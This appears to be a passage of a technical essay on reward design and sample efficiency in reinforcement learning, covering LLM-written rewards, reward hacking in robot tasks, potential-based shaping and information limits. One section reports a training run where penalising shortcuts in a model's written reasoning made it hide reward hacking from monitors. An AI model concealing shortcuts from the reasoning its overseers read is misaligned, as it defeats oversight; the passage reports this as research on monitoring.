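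Controls suggest that much of this improvement came from general information in the prompt rather than from the diagnosis of the model's code. When the model saw only its scores and a request to improve, success was 68.6% in the key-and-door task and 11.5% in the corridor. When it also saw a general list of common mistakes, but no diagnosis of its code, success was 87.6% and 70.7%. The researchers then gave three models the list and a complete description of the simulator before the first draft. A single draft from Claude Opus 5 achieved 91.1% and 84.2%, and revision raised both figures to 99.9%. Across the six combinations of model and task, revision raised average success in five and lowered it in one, but none of the changes was statistically significant after correction for multiple tests.

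The warning signs also produced false alarms on two of the tasks, which involved simulated running and hopping robots. These tasks had no test for success, so the program recorded a success rate of 0 every time. After every round, it reported the combination of high reward and zero success as evidence of reward hacking, and the language model responded by removing useful parts of the reward. Fixing the false alarm did not reliably improve results. On the hopping robot, training for longer on the original reward worked better than any of the revisions.

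### High scores for unwanted behaviour

All of these improvements are measured by F, the designer's score. If F is wrong, the loop will find rewards that produce the wrong behaviour more reliably.

In *Reward Design Agent for Reinforcement Learning*, Lee, Subramanian and colleagues (2026) told a simulated humanoid robot to walk up to a package, stand behind it, maintain contact and push it to a target. The benchmark checks only whether the package reaches the target. Eureka produced a reward that taught the robot to throw the package there.

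The Reward Design Agent tries to catch failures to follow the instruction by having a model watch videos of the trained policy. It splits the instruction into subtasks, scores each one from the video, and identifies what went wrong. When the robot leaned its torso against the package in one round, the system rewrote the reward so that moving the package forward earned points only to the extent that both hands were touching it. By then the robot could already get the package to the target every time, but its score for following the instruction was only 0.30 out of 1. Further rounds raised that score to 0.68.

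On four humanoid tasks, the Reward Design Agent averaged 0.70 for following instructions, against 0.47 for Eureka, but it completed the tasks less often, with a success rate of 42% against 52%. Some of Eureka's extra successes may be unwanted, since it often succeeded through behaviour like the throw. The scores for following instructions came from another language model that watched videos. The Reward Design Agent had improved its rewards using a similar automatic judge, so both judges may miss the same things.

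For BIRD, two raters watched 257 video clips of the policies and scored whether the robot completed the task and whether it did so naturally, meaning in the way they would have expected. Their completion ratings correlated well with the benchmark's score for simple robot-arm tasks (0.78), but less well for tasks that involved caring for a patient (0.36) and for the humanoid (0.26).

The humanoid tasks were walking and crawling. Of the 67 policies the raters saw, nine earned more than 75% of the reference reward. The robots flailed forward under these policies, and the raters judged all nine unnatural. To check whether the learning process was to blame, the team wrote two policies by hand, one that hopped while facing backwards and one that rocked in place. These earned about as much as the learned policies, so the reference reward was at fault.

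In a patient-care task, the robot had to scratch an itch on a simulated patient's arm. One policy scored well on the reference reward but at one point pressed on the arm with a force of more than 3 kilonewtons, roughly the weight of 300 kilograms, which would cause severe pain. The policy did poorly on the benchmark's separate reward for what patients prefer.

The study's main limitation is that it had only two raters, both of whom helped write the paper. They agreed fairly well on completion (a correlation of 0.83) but less on naturalness (0.54), which is partly a matter of taste. Of the 75 clips they considered complete or nearly so, only 11 looked clearly unnatural. A larger panel might well disagree about how a robot arm should close a drawer, but it would be very unlikely to accept rocking in place as walking or a force of 3 kilonewtons as suitable for scratching an itch.

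### A penalty on written reasoning

Penalising bad behaviour like this, the obvious repair, can go wrong in a language model. Many language models write out their reasoning before they answer, and developers read it for signs of cheating, such as a plan to get code past its tests without solving the problem. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a training run at Google in which a penalty for taking shortcuts accidentally penalised this written reasoning too.

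Open discussion of shortcuts fell by 61%, but the share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. Developers who looked only at the reasoning might have concluded that the penalty was working. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), in a passage quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), also reports that signs of reward hacking in the model's solutions rose by 26% during the run. In a comparable run where the penalty could no longer depend on the reasoning, mentions of hacking stayed roughly constant. That comparison is good evidence that the penalty caused the model to mention its shortcuts less often, though the run was small and not part of any production model.

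The case supports part of Byrnes's argument that a penalty for misbehaviour is really a penalty for detected misbehaviour. The penalty lowered the reward for using certain words, and training reduced those words more than it reduced the behaviour. This can happen even if the model does not plan to deceive anyone. Dragan and Popa cite the case as an example of why Google does not penalise what its models write in their reasoning.

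### Whether automation has solved the problem

One could still argue that writing rewards is now largely a solved problem, because language models do it quickly and often better than people. On 12 tabletop tasks, Lee and colleagues report success rates of 90% for the Reward Design Agent and 87% for Eureka, against 74% for the hand-written rewards that came with the tasks. On the humanoid tasks, the hand-written rewards succeeded less than 10% of the time. Wang and colleagues report more mixed results, but there too the generated rewards sometimes did far better.

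One reason to discount these victories is overfitting. Both automated systems chose their rewards by training policies with the same algorithm that Lee and colleagues used for the final comparison, while the people who wrote rewards by hand could not tune them to that setup. Some of the gap may come from this advantage, because a reward's success with one algorithm is weak evidence of its success with another.

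A bigger problem is that five of the six methods had access to scores designed by the benchmark's makers, even though the language models in BIRD never saw the reference reward. On most of the tasks outside the simple robot-arm suite, four of these methods picked the winning draft by how much its policy earned under the reference reward. The search therefore relied on a reward that a person had already written for the task, and it inherited that reward's faults. A robot trained on a model's reward can earn a higher reference score than one trained on the reference reward itself, and it may still rock in place.

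Letting a model judge from video removes the need for a hand-written score, but it introduces new errors. *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* compared its video judge with the benchmark scores and found the largest errors on the best policies, where the judge was off by about 0.42 on a scale from 0 to 1. Human raters were off by about 0.23. In some clips the camera angle hid what the judge was supposed to assess, and the team discovered this only because people looked at the clips. Force is particularly hard to judge from video because a gentle scratch and a crushing one can look much the same.

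Still, the reply is largely right about tasks where success is easy to test, such as opening a drawer. A language model can now do most of the work of finding a reward that an agent can learn from in those tasks. The first premise then holds only in its weakest form, that finding a reward takes many drafts, and those drafts now take little human labour. For scratching an itch, someone still has to think of specifying, before the search begins, how much force is too much.

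However, testing the drafts takes a lot of experience. A typical search in BIRD trained 40 policies for a million steps each, and on the patient-care tasks it used 20 million steps per policy. No physical robot could do this for every new task. DrEureka, a successor of Eureka made for real robots, therefore runs its reward search in simulation and uses the real robot only to compare the final policies.

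## Why rewards that are easy to learn from are often the wrong ones

Many of the faulty rewards described so far included a term for something nobody wanted for its own sake, such as steps forward. Designers add these terms because agents learn slowly when they earn a reward only for success. This connects the two complaints about reinforcement learning, because designers who want faster learning usually reward signs of progress, and every sign of progress is a proxy that the agent may be able to score on without doing the task.

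A reward that is easy to learn from can make learning much faster. OpenAI's agent for Dota, a video game between two teams of five, learned from a weighted sum of game signals that Dota experts had chosen. Mathewson recounts that a version OpenAI trained only on wins and losses learned about ten times more slowly.

Sony's agent for the racing game Gran Turismo earned reward for how fast it advanced around the track. When an opponent was fast enough, the agent learned to follow it, because following brought plenty of reward with little risk of a crash. Sony's researchers had to add a reward for overtaking. A reward for winning the race would have matched their intention better, but an agent that couldn't yet stay on the track would hardly ever have earned it.

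### A bonus for progress

The corridor robot can show how a bonus goes wrong. The corridor now has an extra square at the left-hand end, so its squares run from 0 to 5, and the robot starts on square 3. It earns 1 for stepping onto square 5, where the tray is, and that step ends the trial. With a discount factor of 0.9, going straight to the tray gives a return of 0.9, and wandering forever gives 0.

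To speed up learning, the designer adds a bonus of 1 for every step to the right. Going to the tray now gives

1 + 0.9 × (1 + 1) = 2.8

But the robot can also step right to square 4, step back to square 3, and repeat this forever. It earns the bonus on every second step:

1 + 0.9² + 0.9⁴ + … = 1 / (1 − 0.81) ≈ 5.26

The best policy is now to shuttle between two squares and never deliver anything.

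A smaller bonus would solve the problem in this corridor, since going to the tray is still best with any bonus below about 0.27. But if the designer raises the discount factor to 0.99, later bonuses count for more and the limit drops to about 0.02. A bonus that is safe at one discount factor can therefore be too large at another, even if nothing else changes.

*Policy Invariance Is Not Learning Invariance* (Khabibullaev and Dandekar, 2026) tested a bonus of this kind on an agent that had to cross a nine-by-nine grid while seeing only a small area around itself. The agent earned the bonus for getting closer to the goal and lost nothing for moving away. None of the 20 agents trained with this bonus learned the task. The researchers calculated that an agent moving back and forth between two squares forever could collect about as much as it would get for reaching the goal.

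### A bonus that cancels out

Adding rewards to guide an agent's learning is known as reward shaping. In 1999, Andrew Ng, Daishi Harada and Stuart Russell found a form of it that leaves the best policy unchanged. The designer gives every state s a number Φ(s), its potential, which is a guess at how promising the state is. For a step from s to s′, the agent then receives the bonus

F = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

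The robot gains by moving to a better square, as before, but now it pays when it moves back. Over a whole trial, with discounting, the bonuses add up to

[γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + γ[γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)] + γ²[γΦ(s₃) − Φ(s₂)] + …

The first bracket contains γΦ(s₁), and the second, once multiplied out, contains −γΦ(s₁). These cancel, and so does each later pair, in the way that the sections of a telescope slide into each other. After n steps, only the two ends are left:

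γⁿΦ(sₙ) − Φ(s₀)

The first term disappears if the state that ends the trial has a potential of 0. It also disappears if the trial never ends, because γⁿ shrinks towards 0. In both cases, the bonuses add up to −Φ(s₀), which depends only on where the robot started. Every policy's return from that state shifts by the same amount, so the best policy doesn't change.

In the corridor, each square's potential is its number, except that square 5 has a potential of 0 because the trial ends there. The step from 3 to 4 earns 0.9 × 4 − 3 = 0.6, and the step back earns 0.9 × 3 − 4 = −1.3. One cycle is therefore worth 0.6 + 0.9 × (−1.3) = −0.57, and repeating it forever is worth −3, which is less than the −2.1 for going to the tray.

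Whether the fix punishes loops depends on the choice of potential. If the potential is instead minus the distance to the tray, each cycle earns 0.38. Looping still earns less than going to the tray, because switching to this potential adds just as much to the return from going to the tray.

| Reward | Going to the tray | Back and forth forever | Lead of the tray |
|---|---|---|---|
| Success only | 0.9 | 0 | 0.9 |
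| Plus 1 for each step right | 2.8 | 5.26 | −2.46 |
| Plus shaping, potential = square number | −2.1 | −3 | 0.9 |
| Plus shaping, potential = minus distance | 2.9 | 2 | 0.9 |

The condition on final states matters most when a trial can end in more than one way. *Reward Shaping in Episodic Reinforcement Learning* (Grześ, 2017) gives an example with two exits. One has a reward of 100 and a potential of 10, and the other has a reward of 0 and a potential of 1,000. For any discount factor above about 0.1, the shaped reward makes the exit with a reward of 0 the better choice. Setting both potentials to 0 removes the problem.

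Ng, Harada and Russell also proved that no other form of bonus has this guarantee when the designer knows nothing about how the environment responds or what it rewards. A designer who knows something about these may find other safe bonuses, such as the 0.2 that would have been small enough in the corridor.

### What the theorem leaves open

If potential-based shaping worked as well in practice as in theory, designers could specify what they want with a plain reward for success and add a potential to speed up learning. *Benchmarking Potential Based Rewards*, a study of a running humanoid robot, describes this separation as the method's appeal. It also notes that most successful uses of reinforcement learning in robotics have relied on simpler bonuses that lack the method's guarantee.

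One reason is that the theorem doesn't supply a good potential. Wiewiora (2003) proved that, for several learning algorithms, a potential-based bonus has the same effect as changing the agent's initial estimates of how good its actions are. How much the bonus helps therefore depends on how accurate the designer's guess is. The ideal potential for a square is the return the best policy earns from there, which is 1 on square 4, 0.9 on square 3 and 0.81 on square 2. With this potential, each step towards the tray has a shaped reward of 0 and each step away has a negative one, so the robot could immediately tell a good step from a bad one. But a designer who knew these values would already know the way to the tray.

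A poor potential can make learning slower than no shaping would. *Policy-Invariant Reward Shaping from LLM Feedback* (2026) notes that there is no limit to how much slower, since the bonus may steer the agent away from the parts of the environment it needs to explore. The guarantee covers only which policy is best, not how long an agent takes to find it.

In one of Khabibullaev and Dandekar's tasks, a line of lava with a single gap crosses the grid, and stepping into the lava ends the trial with no reward. Agents learned faster than they did without shaping when the potential measured the shortest walkable route to the goal, but did no better than without shaping when it measured the straight-line distance, which ignores the lava.

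The straight-line potential also led to more than twice as many deaths in the lava early in training. It rises from −1 at the start to 0 at the goal, and the lava must also have a potential of 0 because it ends the trial. Halfway along, a step into the lava therefore earns a bonus of about 0.5, while the best step towards the goal earns about 0.12. The bonuses add up to the same total on either route by the end of the trial, so dying is never the best policy. But an agent that has just started to learn has no reliable estimate of that total, and it receives a large reward for falling in. On a physical robot, even a temporary mistake like this could be expensive.

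Language models can supply potentials with less work. *Automating Potential-based Reward Shaping with Vision Language Model Guidance* (2026) uses a model that interprets images to supply the potential. The model can keep improving the potential during training without losing the guarantee, so its mistakes can slow the agent's learning but can't change which policy is best. The language-model rewards that Wang and colleagues tested lacked this guarantee, so the agent that received 0.02 per step forward could collect reward by walking in circles.

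The theorem also doesn't help when the underlying reward is wrong. If the robot earns 1 for reaching square 5 with or without the letter, every potential-based bonus preserves this fault. *medR* (2026), which applies reinforcement learning to medical treatment, argues that when the reward is based on whether patients die, leaving the best policy unchanged is only good if that reward already defines the ideal treatment. A treatment that keeps a patient alive with lasting damage would score as well as one that does no damage, and shaping would help the agent learn either.

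### When an agent does better with a different reward

The theorem treats any change to the best policy as a failure. This makes sense for an agent that will eventually find the best policy. But an agent that never finds it may produce more of what the designer wants if it learns from a different reward.

*Where Do Rewards Come From?* (Singh, Lewis and Barto, 2009) turned this idea into a formal problem. It distinguishes between the reward an agent learns from and the fitness by which its designer judges it. For a given agent, the optimal reward is the one that leads to the highest expected fitness. Fitness covers everything the agent does while it is still learning, averaged over the environments in which it may have to work. Eureka and its successors try to solve the same problem, but they usually score only the finished policy.

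The researchers tried 3,240 rewards in an earlier version of the food-and-water grid that Booth and colleagues later gave to their participants. They measured fitness as the number of steps without hunger over a lifetime of 75,000 steps. The obvious reward copies this measure, giving a positive number for each step without hunger and 0 otherwise, but it did very poorly. The best reward gave −0.05 for being both hungry and thirsty, −0.01 for only hungry, 1 for only thirsty and 0.5 for neither.

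This reward favours drinking, although drinking doesn't directly increase fitness. The reward helps because a thirsty agent can't eat, and the agent would otherwise have to learn the value of water from meals that come much later. The penalty for thirst had to be small, because larger penalties produced agents that were rarely thirsty but ate too little. The best-performing reward was 0.04 lower when the agent was both hungry and thirsty than when it was only hungry.

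The plain reward that failed here was not wrong in itself, since the algorithms in Booth and colleagues' study could learn from it. Singh and colleagues suspect that their agent explored too little with it. The agent's initial estimates were close to 0, so a small penalty on ordinary steps would soon make the actions it had tried look worse than the ones it hadn't. Subtracting the same small amount from every step's reward doesn't change the best policy in a task that never ends, but it can make an agent like this one explore more.

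In *Internal Rewards Mitigate Agent Boundedness*, Sorg, Singh and Lewis (2010) studied which limits on an agent make it useful to give the agent a reward separate from the designer's. In their first experiment, a simulated bird looks for worms at the ends of three dead-end corridors, and the designer's reward is 1 per worm. The bird plans a fixed number of steps ahead, so if no worm is within that range, every action looks equally good and the bird wanders at random. The researchers added a bonus for actions the bird had not recently taken in its current position, which made it search more systematically.

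With a planning range of 0, the bonus made no difference, because the bird ignored all rewards and acted at random. With a range of 8 or more, the bird could always find a route to the worm, and no other reward did better than the designer's own. Between those ranges, the bonus helped a lot. Some birds with the bonus did as well as birds that planned two steps further without it.

In the second experiment, the bird could plan as far ahead as it liked but could see a worm only when standing on it, and it had no memory of where it had looked. These are the average numbers of worms it ate per 1,000 steps:

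| Agent and reward | Worms per 1,000 steps |
|---|---|
| Limited bird acting at random | 6.0 |
| Limited bird, designer's reward | 0.0086 |
| Limited bird, best reward found | 74.5 |
| Bird that keeps track of where it has looked | 115.3 |

The designer's reward described the goal perfectly, yet it led to worse results than acting at random. In the best reward found, the bonus for varied actions had almost seven times the weight of the reward for eating.

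In another experiment, the bird's sensors could not distinguish two neighbouring squares in a dark room. With the designer's reward, the bird kept entering and leaving the room on the same side, because its faulty model predicted that it would sometimes come out on the other side. With a reward that penalised places where the model made bad predictions, the bird took the long way round and ate 89.5 worms per 1,000 steps, compared with 13.8 under the designer's reward.

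The strongest theoretical argument for separating an agent's reward from its designer's objective is that the objective can be a poor reward for a limited agent to learn from, even if the designer can state it perfectly. All physical agents have limited memory, computation and experience.

However, the argument does not make the objective easier to state. The researchers could find the best reward only because they already had a correct measure of success, the number of worms, and scored every candidate with it.

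The benefit of a separate reward may also shrink as agents improve. Sorg and colleagues conjecture that an agent without limits would gain nothing from one, so giving the agent a better memory or a longer planning range is an alternative to designing a separate reward. A reward tuned to a weak learner can also become misspecified when the learner improves, even if the task and the designer's intention stay the same. For example, a bird that remembered where it had looked, but still earned most of its reward for varying its actions, might pass up worms to do something different.

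### Telling a bad reward from poor learning

When a trained agent does the wrong thing, the designer has to decide whether to change the reward or the training. The behaviour alone often doesn't show which is at fault. *Q-Learning Lab* (Jueng, 2026) demonstrates this with a five-by-five grid made for teaching. The agent starts in one corner, and the goal is eight steps away in the opposite corner. Reaching the goal ends the trial with a reward of 10. Entering either of two pits also ends the trial, normally with a penalty of 10. Any other step carries a penalty of 0.1. The discount factor is 0.95.

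Jueng first changed the reward for falling into a pit to 5. In all ten training runs, the agent learned to head for a pit. The pit is not the best choice under the new reward, even though heading for it looks like reward hacking. It is four steps away and gives a return of about 4.0, while the goal gives 6.38. The agent found the pit first, and falling in ended the trial before the agent could find the goal.

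With a pit reward of 20, the agent again went to a pit in all ten runs. This time the pit gives a return of 16.86, so the agent had learned the best policy for the reward as written. Going to a pit becomes the better choice once the pit reward exceeds about 7.77.

| Pit reward | Return from the pit | Return from the goal | What the agent learned | Best policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 4.0 | 6.38 | go to a pit | go to the goal |
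| 20 | 16.86 | 6.38 | go to a pit | go to a pit |

At 5, the agent might learn the intended route if it explored more or began some trials near the goal. At 20, though, better training would only make it go to the pit more reliably.

Jueng calls the first case an exploration failure and only the second "misspecification", but the distinction is less clear than this suggests. The reward of 5 in the first case is also a mistake, because nobody wanted the agent to earn anything for falling into a pit. That reward attracted the agent. It leaves the best policy unchanged but makes a bad policy much easier to find. Skalse and Abate's requirement that a reward rank imperfect policies correctly addresses this kind of fault.

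Jueng could make the diagnosis because a computer can work out the best policy exactly for a grid of 25 squares. Nobody can do this for a humanoid robot, but the designer can run a rougher test by producing the intended behaviour another way, such as steering the robot by hand, and comparing the return it would earn with the trained agent's. If the intended behaviour would earn more, the agent has failed to learn something that the reward favours. If it would earn less, the reward favours the wrong behaviour. The hand-written hopping and rocking policies in BIRD served a similar purpose.

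### What each revision costs

Every new draft of a reward normally needs a new round of training, so the experience needed for a finished agent is roughly the number of drafts times the number of training steps per draft. A typical BIRD search trained on 40 rewards, which took 40 million steps, or 800 million on the patient-care tasks. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026) report in *MLREF* that Eureka's original setup called for more drafts, with five rounds of 16 rewards.

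The same multiplication applies to the choice between sparse and dense rewards. A dense reward that makes training ten times faster saves no time overall if the designer has to train on ten drafts to get it right. A dense reward was worthwhile for Dota, where OpenAI adjusted the reward weights only a handful of times. A designer who mistakes poor exploration for a bad reward could complete a whole search for a better reward and still have an agent that falls into pits.

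Short tests can reduce the training spent on reward drafts. Wang and colleagues tested each draft for 500 trials, then trained on the final version for 3,000. With three tests, the total was 4,500 trials, 50% more than a single training run. But short tests favour rewards that produce quick early progress, and some of these may lead to worse behaviour later. Another approach is to discard some drafts before training on them. CARD does this, and used about a tenth as many steps as the other methods in BIRD. It performed worse than they did, but *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* describes the gap as smaller than expected given the difference in training.

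Tuning a reward would take less work per task if the same reward could be used for several tasks. Sorg and colleagues took the reward they had tuned for the dark room and used it in a different world, where a fan blew the bird away from the worm. There the bird got 78.2 worms per 1,000 steps, almost as many as the 80.6 it got with a reward tuned for that world. Both worlds were small and fairly similar grids, so this is weak evidence about robots.

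A trial in BIRD's simple robot-arm tasks lasts 500 steps, so a training run of a million steps takes 2,000 trials. At a minute per trial, one real robot could finish the run in about 33 hours, but trying 40 rewards would take it 56 days.

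## Why learning from reward takes so many trials

Even a designer who specifies the reward correctly on the first try needs one full training run. That run is long for several reasons, and a different reward helps with only some of them.

### Finding the first success

An agent that earns a reward only for success has almost nothing to learn from until it succeeds once by luck. For example, suppose a combination lock opens for only one sequence of 20 choices, each between left and right. The agent earns 1 if the lock opens and 0 otherwise. There are 2²⁰ sequences, so an agent that chooses at random needs 1,048,576 attempts on average. An agent that never repeats a sequence still needs about 524,000. No learning algorithm can do better, because each failure rules out one sequence and gives no information about the others.

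Now suppose a light comes on after each correct choice, and the attempt ends at the first mistake. With only two options, a mistake reveals the right choice at that position. The agent therefore fails at most 20 times before it opens the lock, and 10 times on average.

Xu, Nie and colleagues (2025), in *Formalizing Learning from Language Feedback with Provable Guarantees*, analysed a problem with the same structure. An agent has to find a hidden sequence of L reasoning steps, with S possibilities at each step. They calculated how a measure of the problem's difficulty grows under four kinds of feedback:

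| Feedback on an attempt | Growth | 20 steps, 2 options | 20 steps, 10 options |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whether every step was right | S to the power L | 1,048,576 | 10²⁰ |
| Position of the first mistake | S × L | 40 | 200 |
| Correction of the first mistake | L | 20 | 20 |
| The whole correct sequence | constant | 1 | 1 |

The formulas leave out constant factors, so the numbers show proportions and not exact counts of attempts.

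Rewarding each correct choice can help enormously, but the designer must already know which choices are correct. Similarly, the designer of a perfect shaping bonus must already know how to reach the goal. Some tasks provide detailed feedback without requiring a known solution. For example, a computer can report the line where a program crashed even if no one has written a correct version.

The light also doesn't have to be a reward, and the reward can stay at 0 until the lock opens. If the agent can see that an attempt has ended early, it can work out the combination from that alone, as long as something makes it try to get further.

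### Dividing one outcome among many actions

Once the agent has succeeded, it has to work out which of its actions were responsible, a problem called credit assignment. Chen, Jia and colleagues point out in *Outcome-Based Online Reinforcement Learning* (2025) that this is particularly hard in long tasks, where many combinations of actions could have led to the same result.

Some widely used methods don't distinguish good actions from bad ones within an attempt. In Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which developers use to train language models, the model attempts the same question several times. Each attempt's score is its reward minus the group's average, and every token (a word or piece of a word) in the attempt gets that score. If two of eight attempts succeed, the average is 0.25, so each token in a successful attempt gets 0.75 and each token in a failed one gets −0.25. Training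 therefore makes a sound first paragraph in a failed answer less likely and a mistake in a correct answer more likely, and only averaging over many attempts corrects these errors.

An agent must average over more trials when the task is longer. Suppose a robot makes a series of choices, each between a good option worth 1 point and a bad one worth nothing. It tosses a coin for each choice and learns only its total at the end. To find out which option is better at the first choice, it compares its average total after one option with its average total after the other. The true difference is 1 point, but the total also depends on the coin tosses for all the other choices.

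Each coin toss has a variance of ¼, and the variances of independent tosses add up. In a task with H choices, the other choices therefore contribute a variance of (H − 1)/4, or a standard deviation of √(H − 1)/2. If the robot tries each option equally often over n attempts, the standard error of the measured difference is about √((H − 1)/n). To get this down to 0.5, half the true difference, the robot needs

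n = 4(H − 1)

| Choices per attempt | Standard deviation due to the other choices | Attempts needed |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 2.2 | 76 |
| 200 | 7.1 | 796 |
| 2,000 | 22.4 | 7,996 |

The robot can use the same batch of attempts to judge every choice, but the number of attempts it needs grows in proportion to the length of the task.

A value function can remove this noise. Before each choice, the robot predicts how many more points it will get, and it judges the choice by how the outlook changes. With k choices left, it expects k/2 more points. After a good choice it has gained 1 point and expects (k − 1)/2 more, so the change is

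1 + (k − 1)/2 − k/2 = 0.5

After a bad choice, the change is −0.5. Neither figure depends on the length of the task, because luck in the other choices no longer affects them. The method also works if the robot gets its points only at the end, as long as the state includes the number of good choices made so far.

However, the robot has to learn its value function from the same noisy totals. Until the predictions are accurate, they can push its policy in the wrong direction, and more attempts with the same faulty predictions won't average this error away. A value function doesn't help with the first success either. Until the combination lock first opens, the agent has no reason to predict anything but 0 in any state. Value functions have performed worse in language models than plain methods such as GRPO, according to the essay *How Can LLM RL Work Despite Information Theoretic Inefficiency*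 (2026). The essay suggests that extensive pretraining leaves a model so finely adjusted that any consistent error in the training signal damages it.

A reward for each step would also reduce the noise. In *When Does Trajectory-Level Supervision Permit Efficient Offline Reinforcement Learning?*, Ren and Xie (2026) calculated the size of this effect for an agent that learns from a fixed set of recorded attempts, each H steps long. The number of attempts needed to get within a given distance of the best policy grows with H⁴ if each attempt comes only with a total reward, but with H³ if every step has its own. A task of 100 steps could need about 100 times as many attempts when the agent receives only totals. The example that proves this uses a simple chain with two actions and no chance events, so the extra attempts are needed entirely because the rewards are added together.

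These results apply to outcomes that are a sum of rewards, but in the combination lock one wrong choice spoils the whole attempt. For tasks in which every step must succeed, Ren and Xie prove that the number of recorded attempts needed can grow exponentially with the number of steps. With 20 steps, their formula implies that no method can guarantee an expected success rate within 12.5 percentage points of the best from fewer than 262,144 attempts.

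The length of a task matters less than how its steps combine into a result. *Do We Need to Verify Step by Step?* (2025) shows that an algorithm can convert totals into rewards for single steps when the outcome is the sum of those rewards and the recorded attempts cover the relevant actions well. The extra data this requires grows only polynomially with the task's length. Chen and colleagues prove a similar result for agents that gather their own experience. But they also construct a two-step task in which learning from totals takes exponentially more attempts than learning from step rewards.

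They also warn against fitting a model of the step rewards to the totals and then exploring with that model. If the model is wrong, the agent may stay in parts of the environment where it never collects the data needed to correct the model.

### How little one result reveals

Information theory gives a limit on what an agent can learn from a result. If an attempt succeeds with probability p, the average information in finding out whether it succeeded is

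I(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p)

A bit is the information in a fair coin toss. Each result gives the agent 1 bit on average when it succeeds half the time, 0.47 bits when it succeeds 10% of the time, and 0.08 bits at 1%. A robot that makes one attempt a minute and succeeds 1% of the time gets less than 5 bits an hour. The formula is symmetrical, so an agent that succeeds 99% of the time also gets only 0.08 bits per attempt.

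The lock's combination contains 20 bits of information, and a first random attempt yields about 0.00002 bits. With the light, an attempt yields about 2 bits, because it can end at any of 20 positions. At 2 bits per attempt, learning all 20 bits takes about 10 attempts, which fits the average of 10 failures. A designer can also get more information per attempt without changing the reward, by choosing tasks that the agent currently completes about half the time.

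Toby Ord, a philosopher at the University of Oxford, applied this reasoning to language models in the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* (2025). In pretraining, a language model predicts the next token of an existing text and then sees the actual one. Specifying one token from a typical vocabulary takes about 16 bits, so the model can learn at most that much from each prediction. As its predictions improve, the amount it can learn falls to about 3 bits, and Ord thinks it stays there for most of training.

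In reinforcement learning, the model may generate more than 10,000 tokens before it receives a signal of whether its answer was right, so it gets less than 1 bit of information per 10,000 tokens. Ord guesses that an attempt at a long task, such as a software project that takes a person more than an hour, uses about a million tokens. He estimates that the move to reinforcement learning cut the information available per hour of training by a factor of 1,000 to 1,000,000.

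Ord lists several reasons for caution. The figures are upper limits, and a model may learn less than the limit from either kind of training. Scores for partial success could provide more than 1 bit, although Ord doubts that a model could extract more than a few useful bits from them. The bits may also differ in value, since the result of a task is nearly always relevant to that task, while the exact wording of a hasty online comment rarely matters. Ord's best guess is that reinforcement learning can still produce great skill in the trained tasks, but that the model's skills will lack breadth.

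*How Can LLM RL Work Despite Information Theoretic Inefficiency* describes language models that improve substantially after as few as ten training updates, each of which uses many attempts. This would be puzzling if only the number of bits mattered, and not their value. The essay offers an explanation it labels speculative: the few bits from reinforcement learning all concern success at the task, while most of the bits in pretraining concern something else. It explicitly assumes that the reward is correct, since an incorrect reward would make the same few bits reinforce the wrong behaviour just as precisely.

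An experiment in Thinking Machines' *LoRA Without Regret* fits the view that reinforcement learning adds little information. The researchers froze a language model with 8 billion parameters, added about 3 million new ones, and trained only those on mathematics problems. The model learned as well as it did when they trained all of it. With about 10,000 problems and 32 attempts at each, the results could have provided at most about 320,000 bits, which is less than the added parameters can hold. The experiment doesn't measure how much information the model learned, but it shows that the useful changes fit into about 3 million parameters.

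Ord's follow-up, *How Well Does Reinforcement Learning Scale?*, uses OpenAI's published charts for a mathematics test to compare the gains from using more computing power in training and in answering questions. Multiplying the computing power for reinforcement learning by 100 raised the score from about 33% to 66%, while multiplying the computing power for answering questions by 100 raised it from about 20% to 80%. At these rates, training would need 10,000 times as much computing power to match the second gain. Ord remarks that this fits the poor information efficiency of reinforcement learning.

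The objection is that a constant inefficiency can't explain a slower rate of improvement. Suppose the score rises with computing power C as

score = a + b log₁₀ C

If reinforcement learning gets only a ten-thousandth as much out of each unit of computing, C becomes C/10,000 and the score becomes a + b log₁₀ C − 4b. The whole curve drops by 4b, but every tenfold increase in computing still adds b. The slope changes only if the inefficiency gets worse during training.

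Longer attempts could halve the slope. If the length of an attempt grows in proportion to the number of attempts so far, total computing grows with the square of that number, so a hundredfold increase in computing allows only ten times as many attempts. The information argument may therefore explain part of the pattern, but only if attempts grow longer. The pattern itself is also uncertain. Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) replies that there is little data on how reinforcement learning scales, and that the cost of reaching a given level of ability falls fast.

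### Starting from nothing

An agent that begins with random behaviour has to learn everything from the reward. A kitchen robot whose task is to put a cup on the shelf has to learn that the cup belongs there, but also what a cup looks like, how its own arm moves, and what happens when it lets go of something. According to *How Can LLM RL Work Despite Information Theoretic Inefficiency*, this is why earlier reinforcement learning, which usually had no pretraining to build on, was slow.

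The combination lock shows how much a head start helps. An agent that gets each choice right 70% of the time opens the lock about once in 1,250 attempts. At 90%, it succeeds about once in eight. The reward hasn't changed, but the agent now succeeds often enough to learn from it. According to the same essay, this is why developers of language models often add a stage of training on examples close to the target task before reinforcement learning.

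Theorists have worked out how many trials an agent needs when it knows nothing in advance. For tasks with a fixed number of steps, Dann and Brunskill (2015), in *Sample Complexity of Episodic Fixed-Horizon Reinforcement Learning*, proved that the number must grow at least as fast as

(S × A × H² / ε²) × ln(1/(δ + c))

S is the number of states, A the number of actions, H the number of steps in a trial and c a constant. The agent's expected return must come within ε of the best possible, with a probability of failure of at most δ. The formula ignores logarithmic terms and constant factors, so it doesn't give an exact number of trials, but it implies that doubling the number of states doubles the trials required and that halving ε quadruples them. Dann and Brunskill also found an algorithm that comes close to this limit, although the number of trials it requires grows with the square of the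 number of states.

The limit concerns the hardest problems of a given size and assumes that one can list every state and action. It also assumes that the states are unrelated, so learning about one doesn't help the agent in any other. That second assumption is unrealistic for a robot with a camera. A black-and-white image of just 10 by 10 pixels can take 2¹⁰⁰ forms, which is more than 10³⁰. No robot could learn about each form separately, but robots do learn from images because neural networks treat similar images similarly.

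The combination lock is another example. If the agent can see whether its choices so far have been right, the lock has a few dozen states. Otherwise, the state has to include every choice the agent has made, which gives about two million states.

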